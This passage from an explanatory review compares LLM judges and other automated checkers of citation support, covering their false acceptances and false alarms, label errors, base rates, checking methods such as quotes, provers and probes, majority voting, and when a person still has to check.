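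| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.724 | 0.66–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.710 | 0.64–0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.708 | 0.64–0.77 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.671 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.59–0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.649 | 0.56–0.72 |

All the intervals for support overlap, so no judge was reliably better than the rest, although Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B. The judges may still differ slightly, because only 115 of the 624 citations supported their claims, which is too few to reveal a small difference.

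Even Opus 4.6's narrow lead on support is doubtful, because it was one of six models that proposed labels for the answer key before a human reviewer checked them. GPT-5-mini, which came first on topic, was another.

The topic scores differ more clearly, but this is partly because of the instructions. Judges had to consider whether the page provided "supporting information for the claims", which mixes topic with support. As a result, some judges made mistakes such as calling the calculus textbook irrelevant to a false claim about calculus.

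### When checkers reject good citations

Two judges with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the citations that supported their claims (about 21), while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% (about 54). The published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini also accepted about 71 bad citations, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted only 12.

Leung and colleagues' conclusion that the main failure is rejecting supported citations holds for GPT-OSS-120B but not for GPT-5.4-mini, which made more than three times as many false acceptances as false alarms. Leung and colleagues also point out that the judges rejected at least 86% of even the subtlest alterations, such as crediting a discovery to the wrong person. However, these two judges rejected 74% and 88% of all the citations, and a judge that strict will reject most altered citations whether or not it notices the alterations.

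False alarms were much more common in a test reported in *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The test used CiteME, a set of 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one citation removed. GPT-4o had to judge whether a given paper was the right one to cite. The table shows its recall, here the percentage of correct citations it accepted.

| What GPT-4o saw of the cited paper | No worked examples | With worked examples |
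|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | 17 | 16 |
| Full text | 36 | 38 |

GPT-4o never accepted a wrong paper, but it rejected more than 80% of the correct ones when given only the abstract. Choi and colleagues attribute this to its limited knowledge of the field, since even small differences in terminology misled it.

Some of these rejections may have been sensible. Papers often cite a detail that the abstract leaves out, and a strict checker that sees only the abstract should reject such a citation. Recall more than doubled with the full text, which fits this explanation, but GPT-4o still rejected over 60% of correct citations. The test also treated the paper that the original author had cited as the right answer, though other papers may support the sentence just as well. People who tried to work out the missing citation named the original paper only 69% of the time.

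Truncating the source can accidentally cause the same false alarms. Goo and colleagues warn that checking a claim against only the beginning of a cited passage makes unsupported citations seem several times more common than they are.

A checker that judges citations one at a time can also reject good ones. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) use the example of a question asking when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. The documents support the answer only together. Onweller et al. and Leung et al. both judged each citation separately, so they would count a correct sentence with two such references as two failures.

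Models also sometimes leave out necessary references. When GPT-5.2 correctly answered questions that needed only one document, it always cited that document. For one set of questions that required combining several, it cited 87% of the documents needed. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish a correct answer with incomplete citations from a wrong answer, which no citation could support.

### The same citations, five different failure rates

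The same report can look reliable or unreliable depending on how strict a checker the evaluator chooses. Goo and colleagues had five checkers judge the same citations in scientific answers by four open models, including two from the Qwen3.6 family. The most lenient checker found about 3% of the citations unsupported, and the strictest found up to 18%.

The researchers also tested the checkers on 208 claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human labels.

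| Checker | Supported claims accepted (%) | Unsupported claims rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a small model trained on citations | 90 | 54 |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a research system | 50 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 92 |
| RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool | 30 | 96 |
| DeBERTa, a small entailment classifier | 25 | 97 |

AttrScore accepted nearly half of the unsupported claims, and DeBERTa rejected three-quarters of the supported ones. Goo and colleagues therefore argue that the strict checkers' high failure rates consist largely of false alarms. This is probably right, but we can't tell from the table what share of the failures are false alarms. If DeBERTa had also rejected 75% of the supported claims in the models' answers, it would have flagged far more than 18% of the citations, unless most of them were bad. Its error rate must have been much lower there than on SciFact.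 A checker's error rate on one collection is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another.

The checkers also flagged different citations. For two checkers, agreement on what to flag is

2 × citations that both flag / (citations the first flags + citations the second flags)

The overlap between the citations that two checkers flag can be scored from 0, if they have none in common, to 1, if they flag exactly the same ones. Among three of the checkers, the score was between 0.27 and 0.30, though they agreed closely on which citations were supported. Another checker accepted between 60% and 80% of the citations that one checker flagged, so an editor who switched checkers would receive a mostly different list of problems.

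All five checkers are small or date from 2024. The more recent judges in Leung and colleagues' study agreed with one another on 77% to 94% of verdicts, but that range includes the easy cases, on which Goo and colleagues' checkers also agreed. It therefore doesn't by itself show that the newer judges are better.

### Checking a claim against a short quotation

Checking is easier when the evidence is one or two sentences long. Zhang and colleagues required 14 models to back every clinical claim with an exact quote, then used DeepSeek V4 Flash to judge whether the quotes supported the claims. Two of the researchers labelled 70 of the same cases without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts.

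The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two judges always agree. The two people had a kappa of 0.85. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 0.86 with one and 0.81 with the other, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that a 2026 model can judge support reliably when it has little to read and detailed instructions, though 70 cases is a small sample. Another model, Grok 4.3, had a lower kappa of 0.65 with DeepSeek.

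In most of the faults it found, the claim added a small detail that was not in its quote. One claim by Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The quote recommended the aspirin but gave no starting date. A claim by GLM-5.2 included doses for two statins, but its quote mentioned the statins without doses. Quotes rarely contradicted the claims they came with.

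No model supported all its claims with exact and sufficient quotes. GPT-5 mini did best, doing so for 78.3% of its claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 managed only 24.9%, partly because almost a third of its quotes weren't exact. Detecting an altered quote takes no judgement, because a program can search for the quote in the source.

### How many of the errors are bad labels?

A checker's score depends on labels written by people, who make mistakes and disagree with each other. A defensible answer counts as an error if it conflicts with a wrong label.

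Seo and colleagues investigated this with 1,749 examples from 14 collections. Four models judged every example, and for about 40% at least one model disagreed with the label. Three LLM judges then reviewed the reasoning behind these disagreements and kept the 344 examples where they found no fault in it. Finally, two people examined each of the 344. They found

- 117 examples with the wrong label
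- 159 ambiguous examples
- 68 examples where the model was wrong

So in four out of five of these apparent errors, the label was wrong or debatable. That fraction doesn't apply to all model errors, because the LLM judges had already removed the disagreements with weak reasoning. The 276 examples with a wrong or debatable label are roughly 39% of the about 700 examples that had at least one disagreement.

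The corrections changed labels from unsupported to supported more often than the reverse. In one set of news summaries, the number of unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21, while the number of supported examples rose from 47 to 62. At least in that set, many apparent false acceptances were correct.

The ambiguous examples fell into several types:

| Source of the ambiguity | Share (%) | Typical case |
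|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7 | The document gives part of a person's name and the claim gives all of it |
| Language | 29.6 | A phrase has more than one reasonable meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1 | The document has "H₂O" and the claim has "water" |
| Numbers | 10.1 | The document has 1,000.3 and the claim has 1,000 |
| Other | 2.5 | |

Most of these are disputes about how strict the standard for support should be. The "H₂O" case raises the same problem as the chemist's ferrous sulfate. Seo and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the examples in the first round, although these examples were unusually hard. More annotators wouldn't necessarily have resolved the disagreements, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had found for entailment in general.

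Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the models' ranking. The table shows macro-F1 scores for the five models that ranked highest before these changes.

| Checker | Original labels | Rank | Corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
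| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

With the original labels, someone choosing a checker would have preferred MiniCheck to o1. With the corrected ones, o1 is four points ahead.

However, the method probably favoured general-purpose models. Annotators reviewed only labels that at least one of four such models had disputed, so a wrong label that all four accepted stayed in the test. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but o1 and Claude probably behave similarly, while MiniCheck had special training and may not. The annotators also saw a model's reasoning before deciding, and a plausible argument can sway people as well as model judges. Bad labels may therefore affect the ranking less than the results suggest.

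On the ambiguous examples alone, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4, far worse than guessing, while MiniCheck had 30.9. General-purpose models like o1 were bound to score badly on these examples, which were included because such models' answers had differed from the labels. Seo and colleagues instead suspect that the collections followed different rules for ambiguous cases.

When a model disagrees with a benchmark's label, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. *AttributionBench* includes the claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. The evidence was a sentence saying that, by 2026, it would be 24 years since Ireland had last played in the finals. The annotators labelled the claim as supported, but GPT-3.5 rejected it after placing Ireland's last appearance in 1994. Li and colleagues considered the label wrong because they thought nobody could infer the claim from the extract.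 But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the label seems correct, provided that "the finals" means the World Cup finals.

Bad labels explain a substantial part of the measured errors, but even after the corrections, the best models fell well short of a perfect score. A checker that takes "fell out of favor" to mean "became a traitor" is wrong under any reasonable standard.

### What the error rates mean for an editor

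The share of a checker's flags that will be right depends on both its error rates and the *base rate*, which is the share of claims that are unsupported. An editor therefore can't work it out from the error rates alone, even if they are accurate.

Suppose a report contains 1,000 cited claims, 100 of them unsupported. A checker catches 85 of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 supported ones.

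| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Supported claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

The checker correctly classifies 85% of the unsupported claims and 90% of the supported ones, but 90 of its 175 flags (51%) are false alarms. Of the 825 claims it passes, 15 (1.8%) are unsupported.

The general formulas show how the base rate enters. Let *u* be the share of claims that are unsupported, *c* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of supported claims that it flags. Then

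share of flags that are false alarms = *f*(1 − *u*) / [*cu* + *f*(1 − *u*)]

share of passed claims that are unsupported = (1 − *c*)*u* / [(1 − *c*)*u* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *u*)]

In many benchmarks, half the claims are unsupported. There, only 11% of the same checker's flags would be false alarms, but 14% of the claims it passed would be unsupported. In a careful report with only 20 unsupported claims in 1,000, 85% of its flags would be false alarms, but it would pass only 3 unsupported claims. The results differ across the three cases only because the share of unsupported claims does.

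The next table applies the error rates of two of Leung and colleagues' judges to the report with 100 unsupported claims. The figures are rough because real mistakes differ from deliberately inserted ones and a judge's error rates vary between collections.

| Error rates from | Unsupported claims caught | False alarms | Total flags | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 85 | 90 | 175 | 15 |
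| GPT-5.4-mini | 86 | 165 | 251 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98 | 423 | 521 | 2 |

Seo and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes for each example. At that pace, an editor would take 67 hours to check all 1,000 claims without a model, 17 hours to recheck GPT-5.4-mini's flags and 35 hours to recheck GPT-OSS-120B's. Using GPT-OSS-120B, the stricter judge, would take the editor 18 more hours and catch 12 more unsupported claims. The extra time may be worth it for a clinical guideline, but probably not for a newsletter.

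## What makes a checker stricter?

A good method has to prevent false acceptances without causing too many false alarms, because a checker that rejects everything is useless to an editor. It should therefore tie the verdict more closely to the source. REAL does this by training a model to drop its verdict when the evidence is removed, and CLASH does it by bringing scattered clauses together before a model judges them. Other methods change how the model reasons, what evidence it has to show, or whether it makes the final decision.

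### Longer reasoning or a list of checks?

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared how well small Qwen3 models chose the better of two answers with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it responds. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 79% accuracy without thinking and 90% with it, and thinking took less than twice the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and took eight times the computation.

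The researchers also added misleading cues and recorded how often the 4-billion-parameter model kept its choice.

| Change | Choice kept, no thinking (%) | Choice kept, thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Statement that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Label naming an answer's author, such as "Human Expert" | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Label giving the author's gender, race or similar | 87.8 | 93.2 |
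| Irrelevant sentence about the author's volunteer work | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Longer version of the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Thinking helped least against labels naming the author, and on the hardest conversational questions it made the model slightly more sensitive to them. The figures also include some chance variation, because the models' wording was partly random and their answers would sometimes have changed without any cue. A model can also keep its choice and still be wrong. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on two of the four kinds of question even with thinking, so thinking can't make up for a model that is too weak.

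For questions about safety, a written list of criteria worked better than thinking (95% accuracy against 88%). Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, applied a similar idea to checking claims. They borrowed a technique that language students use for true-or-false reading exercises. The model first splits a claim into simple facts, then puts each fact through four checks in order:

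1. Does the source mention the subject and object of the fact?
2. Does it support the fact's description of them?
3. Does it support the relation between them?
4. Can a reader infer whatever remains from the source?

In an example from Ye and colleagues, the source states that ice can turn into liquid water and water into vapour, "and vice versa", and the claim is "Vapour can change into ice". The claim passes the first two checks because the source mentions both vapour and ice, and the claim adds no description of either. The source doesn't state that vapour changes into ice, but the model doesn't reject the claim yet. At the fourth check, it can infer from "vice versa" that vapour changes into water and water into ice. But if a report has "may reduce" and the claim has "reduces", the claim should fail the fourth check, because nothing in the report removes the doubt.

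Ye and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. On LLM-AggreFact, the method raised Qwen3-4B from 72.1 to 75.6, close to the 75.9 that GPT-4o scored when asked directly. Qwen3-30B rose from 74.7 to 76.3. The gains are modest, and balanced accuracy doesn't show whether they came from accepting fewer unsupported claims or rejecting fewer supported ones.

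With the same prompt, the ordinary models were more accurate than the thinking versions and used over 80% fewer tokens. Long reasoning therefore added nothing once the model had the four checks, but this doesn't show that an ordinary model with the checks would beat a thinking model with an ordinary prompt. Jayarao and colleagues' results may differ because their questions included mathematics and programming, which need more working out than comparing a claim with a text.

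The main remaining fault was excessive strictness about small differences in wording. The fourth check could also let in guesses that the source doesn't justify. An editor who needs strict support could leave that check out and forbid inference. This change lowered the scores by 0.4 points for Qwen3-30B and 2.2 for Qwen3-4B. Some of that loss is probably not a fault, because the benchmark's labels allow reasonable inferences.

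### Quotations that a program can match

A stricter checker must quote the words in the source that support a claim, rather than just assert that the source supports it. An ordinary program can then search the source for the quote, without relying on the model's judgment.

The program needs to allow some differences between a quote and its source. The one that Zhang and colleagues used accepted a quote if it matched the source exactly, differed only in details such as capitalization, or marked a gap in the middle with an ellipsis. Almost a quarter of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes passed only because the program ignored details such as capitalization. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests the detection of invented legal citations, uses similar rules. An ellipsis may stand only for omitted text, and the search skips words with a bracketed change, such as "[W]here".

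A genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim. Suppose a report contains these two sentences: "Early articles suggested that the vaccine reduces hospital stays in all adults. The trial found no such benefit below the age of 65." A checker could quote "the vaccine reduces hospital stays in all adults" to support that claim, and the program would find every word, even though the report mentions the idea only to reject it. An ellipsis can also reverse the meaning of a quote by turning "did not reduce" into "did ... reduce". Whoever makes the final judgement therefore needs the surrounding sentences as well as the quote.

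A claim can also go beyond a quote that is fair to its source. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 that had genuine quotes but were not fully supported by them. Of these, 347 added something that was not in the quote, 40 made the recommendation stronger, 9 widened the population and 5 turned an association into a cause. String matching can't detect any of these additions and changes. Instructing models that the quotes must support every point of the claim helped most of them, but a gap remained.

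Requiring a quote can also cause false alarms, because a model may fail to find the right passage. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models were much worse at locating the exact evidence in a document than at citing the right document.

Zhang and colleagues' models quoted to support their own answers, so the results don't show whether a checker accepts fewer bad claims when it has to quote. The checkers in Deng and colleagues' deletion experiment had to cite sentences, and they often kept their verdicts after those sentences were deleted. The surest benefit of quotation is that a person can check the verdict quickly.

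### Letting a prover decide

A *theorem prover* is a program that determines whether a conclusion follows from premises written in formal logic. It uses only those premises, so it can't show belief bias. But a language model still has to translate the text into logic.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes such a system for syllogisms. Take the argument that all mammals walk, whales are mammals, and therefore whales walk. The system would handle it in three steps:

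1. Qwen3-4B translates each sentence into a formula. The first becomes ∀*x* (mammal(*x*) → walks(*x*)), which means that anything that is a mammal walks. The others become ∀*x* (whale(*x*) → mammal(*x*)) and ∀*x* (whale(*x*) → walks(*x*)).
2. A simple program rewrites the formulas in the notation of a prover called Prover9.
3. Prover9 checks whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. That would take a whale that doesn't walk. But the whale would be a mammal, and all mammals walk, so this is impossible and the argument is valid.

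The system got 95.29% of the test syllogisms right, with a content effect of 3.21, here measured in percentage points of accuracy. The next table shows how changing parts of the system affected its results on a separate set of 500 syllogisms.

| Set-up | Accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.8 | 2.3 |
| Model writes directly in Prover9's notation | 86.0 | 12.2 |
| Model judges the original sentences, no prover | 84.2 | 14.7 |
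| Model translates, then judges the formulas itself | 79.2 | 20.2 |

Formal notation alone did not help. The model did worse when judging its own formulas than when judging plain English, and it showed a larger content effect. The formulas still contained words such as "mammal", which may have allowed the model's beliefs to keep influencing its judgments.

The system's remaining content effect may be pure chance. If a system has accuracy *a* whatever the plausibility, and the test has *N* syllogisms in each combination of valid or invalid and plausible or implausible, the expected score is

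content effect ≈ 200 √(*a*(1 − *a*) / π*N*)

The test had 191 syllogisms, or about 48 per group. For an accuracy of 95.29%, the formula gives about 3.5, slightly more than the system's actual score.

Other entries depend heavily on the translation. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash replaces the terms with letters, as in "All B are A", and fixed rules determine whether the pattern is valid. This system got every English syllogism right, with no content effect, but it had little to correct because Gemini alone had already scored 98.43%, with a content effect of 2.13.

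A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct translation. In the example that Muhamad and colleagues use to explain their method, one premise is "Some housecats enjoy chasing mice", but neither translated premise mentions chasing mice. The translation is wrong, but the verdict is still right because both the original argument and the translated one are invalid.

A mistranslation usually breaks the chain of reasoning that makes an argument valid, but an invalid argument usually stays invalid when mistranslated. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) had language models translate syllogisms for Z3, another logic program. This method correctly judged about 98% of the invalid arguments but only 52% of the valid ones. One premise, "There are no humans that are not made of glass", means that all humans are made of glass, but the model seems to have translated it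 as "No humans are made of glass".

### Why ordinary prose resists translation

Syllogisms are about the easiest texts to translate into formal logic. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of the field, describes provers as reliable but dependent on precise input. Prose is seldom precise, and *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) lists the main difficulties as unclear references, the scope of words such as "all", negation, words such as "may", and unstated background knowledge. According to *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), models sometimes leave out part of a statement, and an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct formula.

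The vaccine sentence has several of these problems. The agency *said* that the vaccine *may* reduce hospital stays, and ordinary first-order logic has no symbol for either word. If the translation drops both, the sentence becomes "the vaccine reduces hospital stays". The prover would then return what looks like a proof of the claim that the checker should reject.

Contracts contain many gaps that readers fill without noticing. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 400 examples from a collection of confidentiality agreements by strict logic, and 71 changed from entailment to neutral. In one, the contract allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it, and the claim is that the recipient may use it only for purposes *stated in the agreement*. A lawyer might accept this claim, but it does not strictly follow,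 because the agreement might not state the purpose.

Wang and colleagues then compared five models' own verdicts with the verdicts Z3 reached from the models' translations. The table gives errors as a percentage of all examples. False acceptances are neutral claims labeled entailed, and false alarms are entailed claims labeled neutral.

| Model | False acceptances, model alone | False acceptances, Z3 | False alarms, model alone | False alarms, Z3 |
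|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 27.3 |

Z3 made all five checkers stricter, but it raised overall accuracy only for Claude, from 63.1% to 74.5%, and lowered it for the other four. Even for Claude, the errors listed for Z3 add up to about 12% of the examples, while its accuracy implies that 25.5% were wrong. The remaining failures were presumably translations that would not run, so some of the drop in false acceptances may only reflect missing verdicts.

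The models were also asked to reach a verdict from the formulas as a solver would. Claude's accuracy rose to 83.0%, but all five models sometimes skipped the logic and reported verdicts that disagreed with those of the solver, Z3. Anyone who wants a formal check should therefore run the solver rather than rely on a model's report of what it would find.

### What a judge encodes but doesn't report

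A judge model may encode better information about a text than its score suggests. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B while they rated news summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers recorded each model's internal state just before it gave its rating, then trained *probes*, simple statistical models, to predict experts' ratings from a few dozen features of that state.

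The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 summaries not used to train the probes. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

| Criterion | Gemma, stated score | Gemma, probe | Qwen, stated score | Qwen, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
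| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes beat the models' stated scores in seven of the eight cases, although both gains for relevance were small enough to be chance. For consistency with the source, the criterion closest to textual support, the probe clearly beat Qwen's stated score but fell short of Gemma's, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to checkers.

The gap is largest for fluency, partly because the judges' instructions asked for text without formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case, which the experts evidently had not minded. The probes also had the advantage of learning from experts' ratings. To account for this, Haldar and colleagues trained a similar probe on the judge's output, but it still did worse than the one that used internal features.

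The results don't show that the judges use these features when they choose a score. A probe also requires a model with open weights and many expert ratings. Haldar and colleagues recommend probes for diagnosing a judge, not for replacing its score.

### Five tests for any checker

People who can see only a checker's answers can still test it by changing the input. Each test in this table has a predictable result.

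| Test | Correct result | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every sentence that supports the claim | The verdict changes from supported to neutral | Reliance on memory |
| Swap the publishers' names on two documents | The verdict on what each text supports stays the same | Response to authority cues |
| Reverse the order of the documents or answer options | The verdict stays the same | Preference for a position |
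| Insert a sentence that contradicts another | The checker names both sentences | Missed contradictions |
| Submit a consistent document | The checker reports no contradiction | False alarms |

The first test, which removes the supporting sentence from a source, needs a familiar claim, because a model can't recall a fact it hasn't seen before. Someone also has to check that nothing left in the source supports the claim. If the checker passes, a harder version removes only one necessary detail. Wang and colleagues made pairs of claims that differ in one such detail. In one example, a contract covers information however one party "disclosed or recorded" it. This supports the claim that confidential information may include recorded information, but under their strict labels it doesn't support the same claim about information conveyed verbally.

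Swapping a text's source label should affect whether the text supports "the health agency said that the vaccine may reduce hospital stays" if the label is the only evidence of who said it. A checker that ignores the label in this case has made a provenance error. The swap should not affect whether the text supports "the vaccine may reduce hospital stays", because that claim doesn't mention a source.

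The order test works with separate documents or answer options, but not with the sentences of a story, where order can change the meaning. It also doesn't involve swapping the source and the claim, because a source can entail a claim without the claim entailing the source.

The last two tests should be run together, because a checker that reports a contradiction in every document will pass the fourth and fail the fifth. The best control is the same document without the inserted sentence, after a person has confirmed that it is consistent. The tester should place contradictions at several points in a long document, including some that are far apart.

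It is worth submitting some unchanged inputs twice, to see how often the verdict varies by chance. A handful of successes also proves little. If a checker passes *n* independent tests without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at the usual 95% confidence level. That is about 14% after 20 tests and 3% after 100.

### Do more judges help?

Taking the majority verdict of several models can catch mistakes, but not if they all make the same ones. If nine judges are each right 68% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority should be right much more often than any one of them.

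Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 entailment problems from MultiNLI, each labelled by 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On SNLI, the best model scored 84.2% and the majority vote 77.7%.

A formula from survey research converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If *k* is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, then

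effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The correlation between the nine judges' errors, φ, was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/φ, about 2.6. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same company. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the accuracy of the majority vote to 69.2%.

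Some of these shared errors may be disagreements about the standard. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many problems on which people disagree. If the models all read more strictly than most people do, they will be marked wrong on the same problems. But this can't explain all the shared errors, because the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes even on the problems where at least 80% of people agreed.

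Voting is still useful to an editor who has no answer key and so can't know which judge is best. The average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, and the majority did 4.5 points better. An editor who has an answer key, perhaps from the five tests, should probably use the best judge alone and save the cost of running the other eight.

A second checker is more useful if it makes different errors from the first. Akinfaderin and Diallo had five model set-ups vote on 960 syllogisms and used the solver Z3 only to settle three-to-two votes. Z3 overturned 30 majority verdicts, 19 of them correctly, which raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%. The content effect fell from 3.39 to 2.85. The net gain was only eight syllogisms, and Z3 could not correct errors that all five set-ups shared.

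### When a person still has to check

Disagreement among judges is a good reason to have a person check the claim. Kohli's nine models were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous and 63.1% of the time when at least one dissented. But they disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 problems, so on difficult material this rule would send most claims to a person.

The nine models were wrong about one in eleven of the claims on which they all agreed. Sending only disputed claims to a person will miss all of these errors. An editor should therefore also read a random sample of the claims that every model passed, and all of those that could do serious harm if wrong, such as a drug dose.

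A person also has to decide what counts as support. Even with strict written definitions, Wang and colleagues' two annotators agreed on only 81% of the contract examples. Most of their disagreements were about whether a claim needed an unstated assumption, and a logician settled them. An editor can decide in advance which assumptions readers may make, and judge each claim against the source before reading the model's explanation, which could sway the decision.
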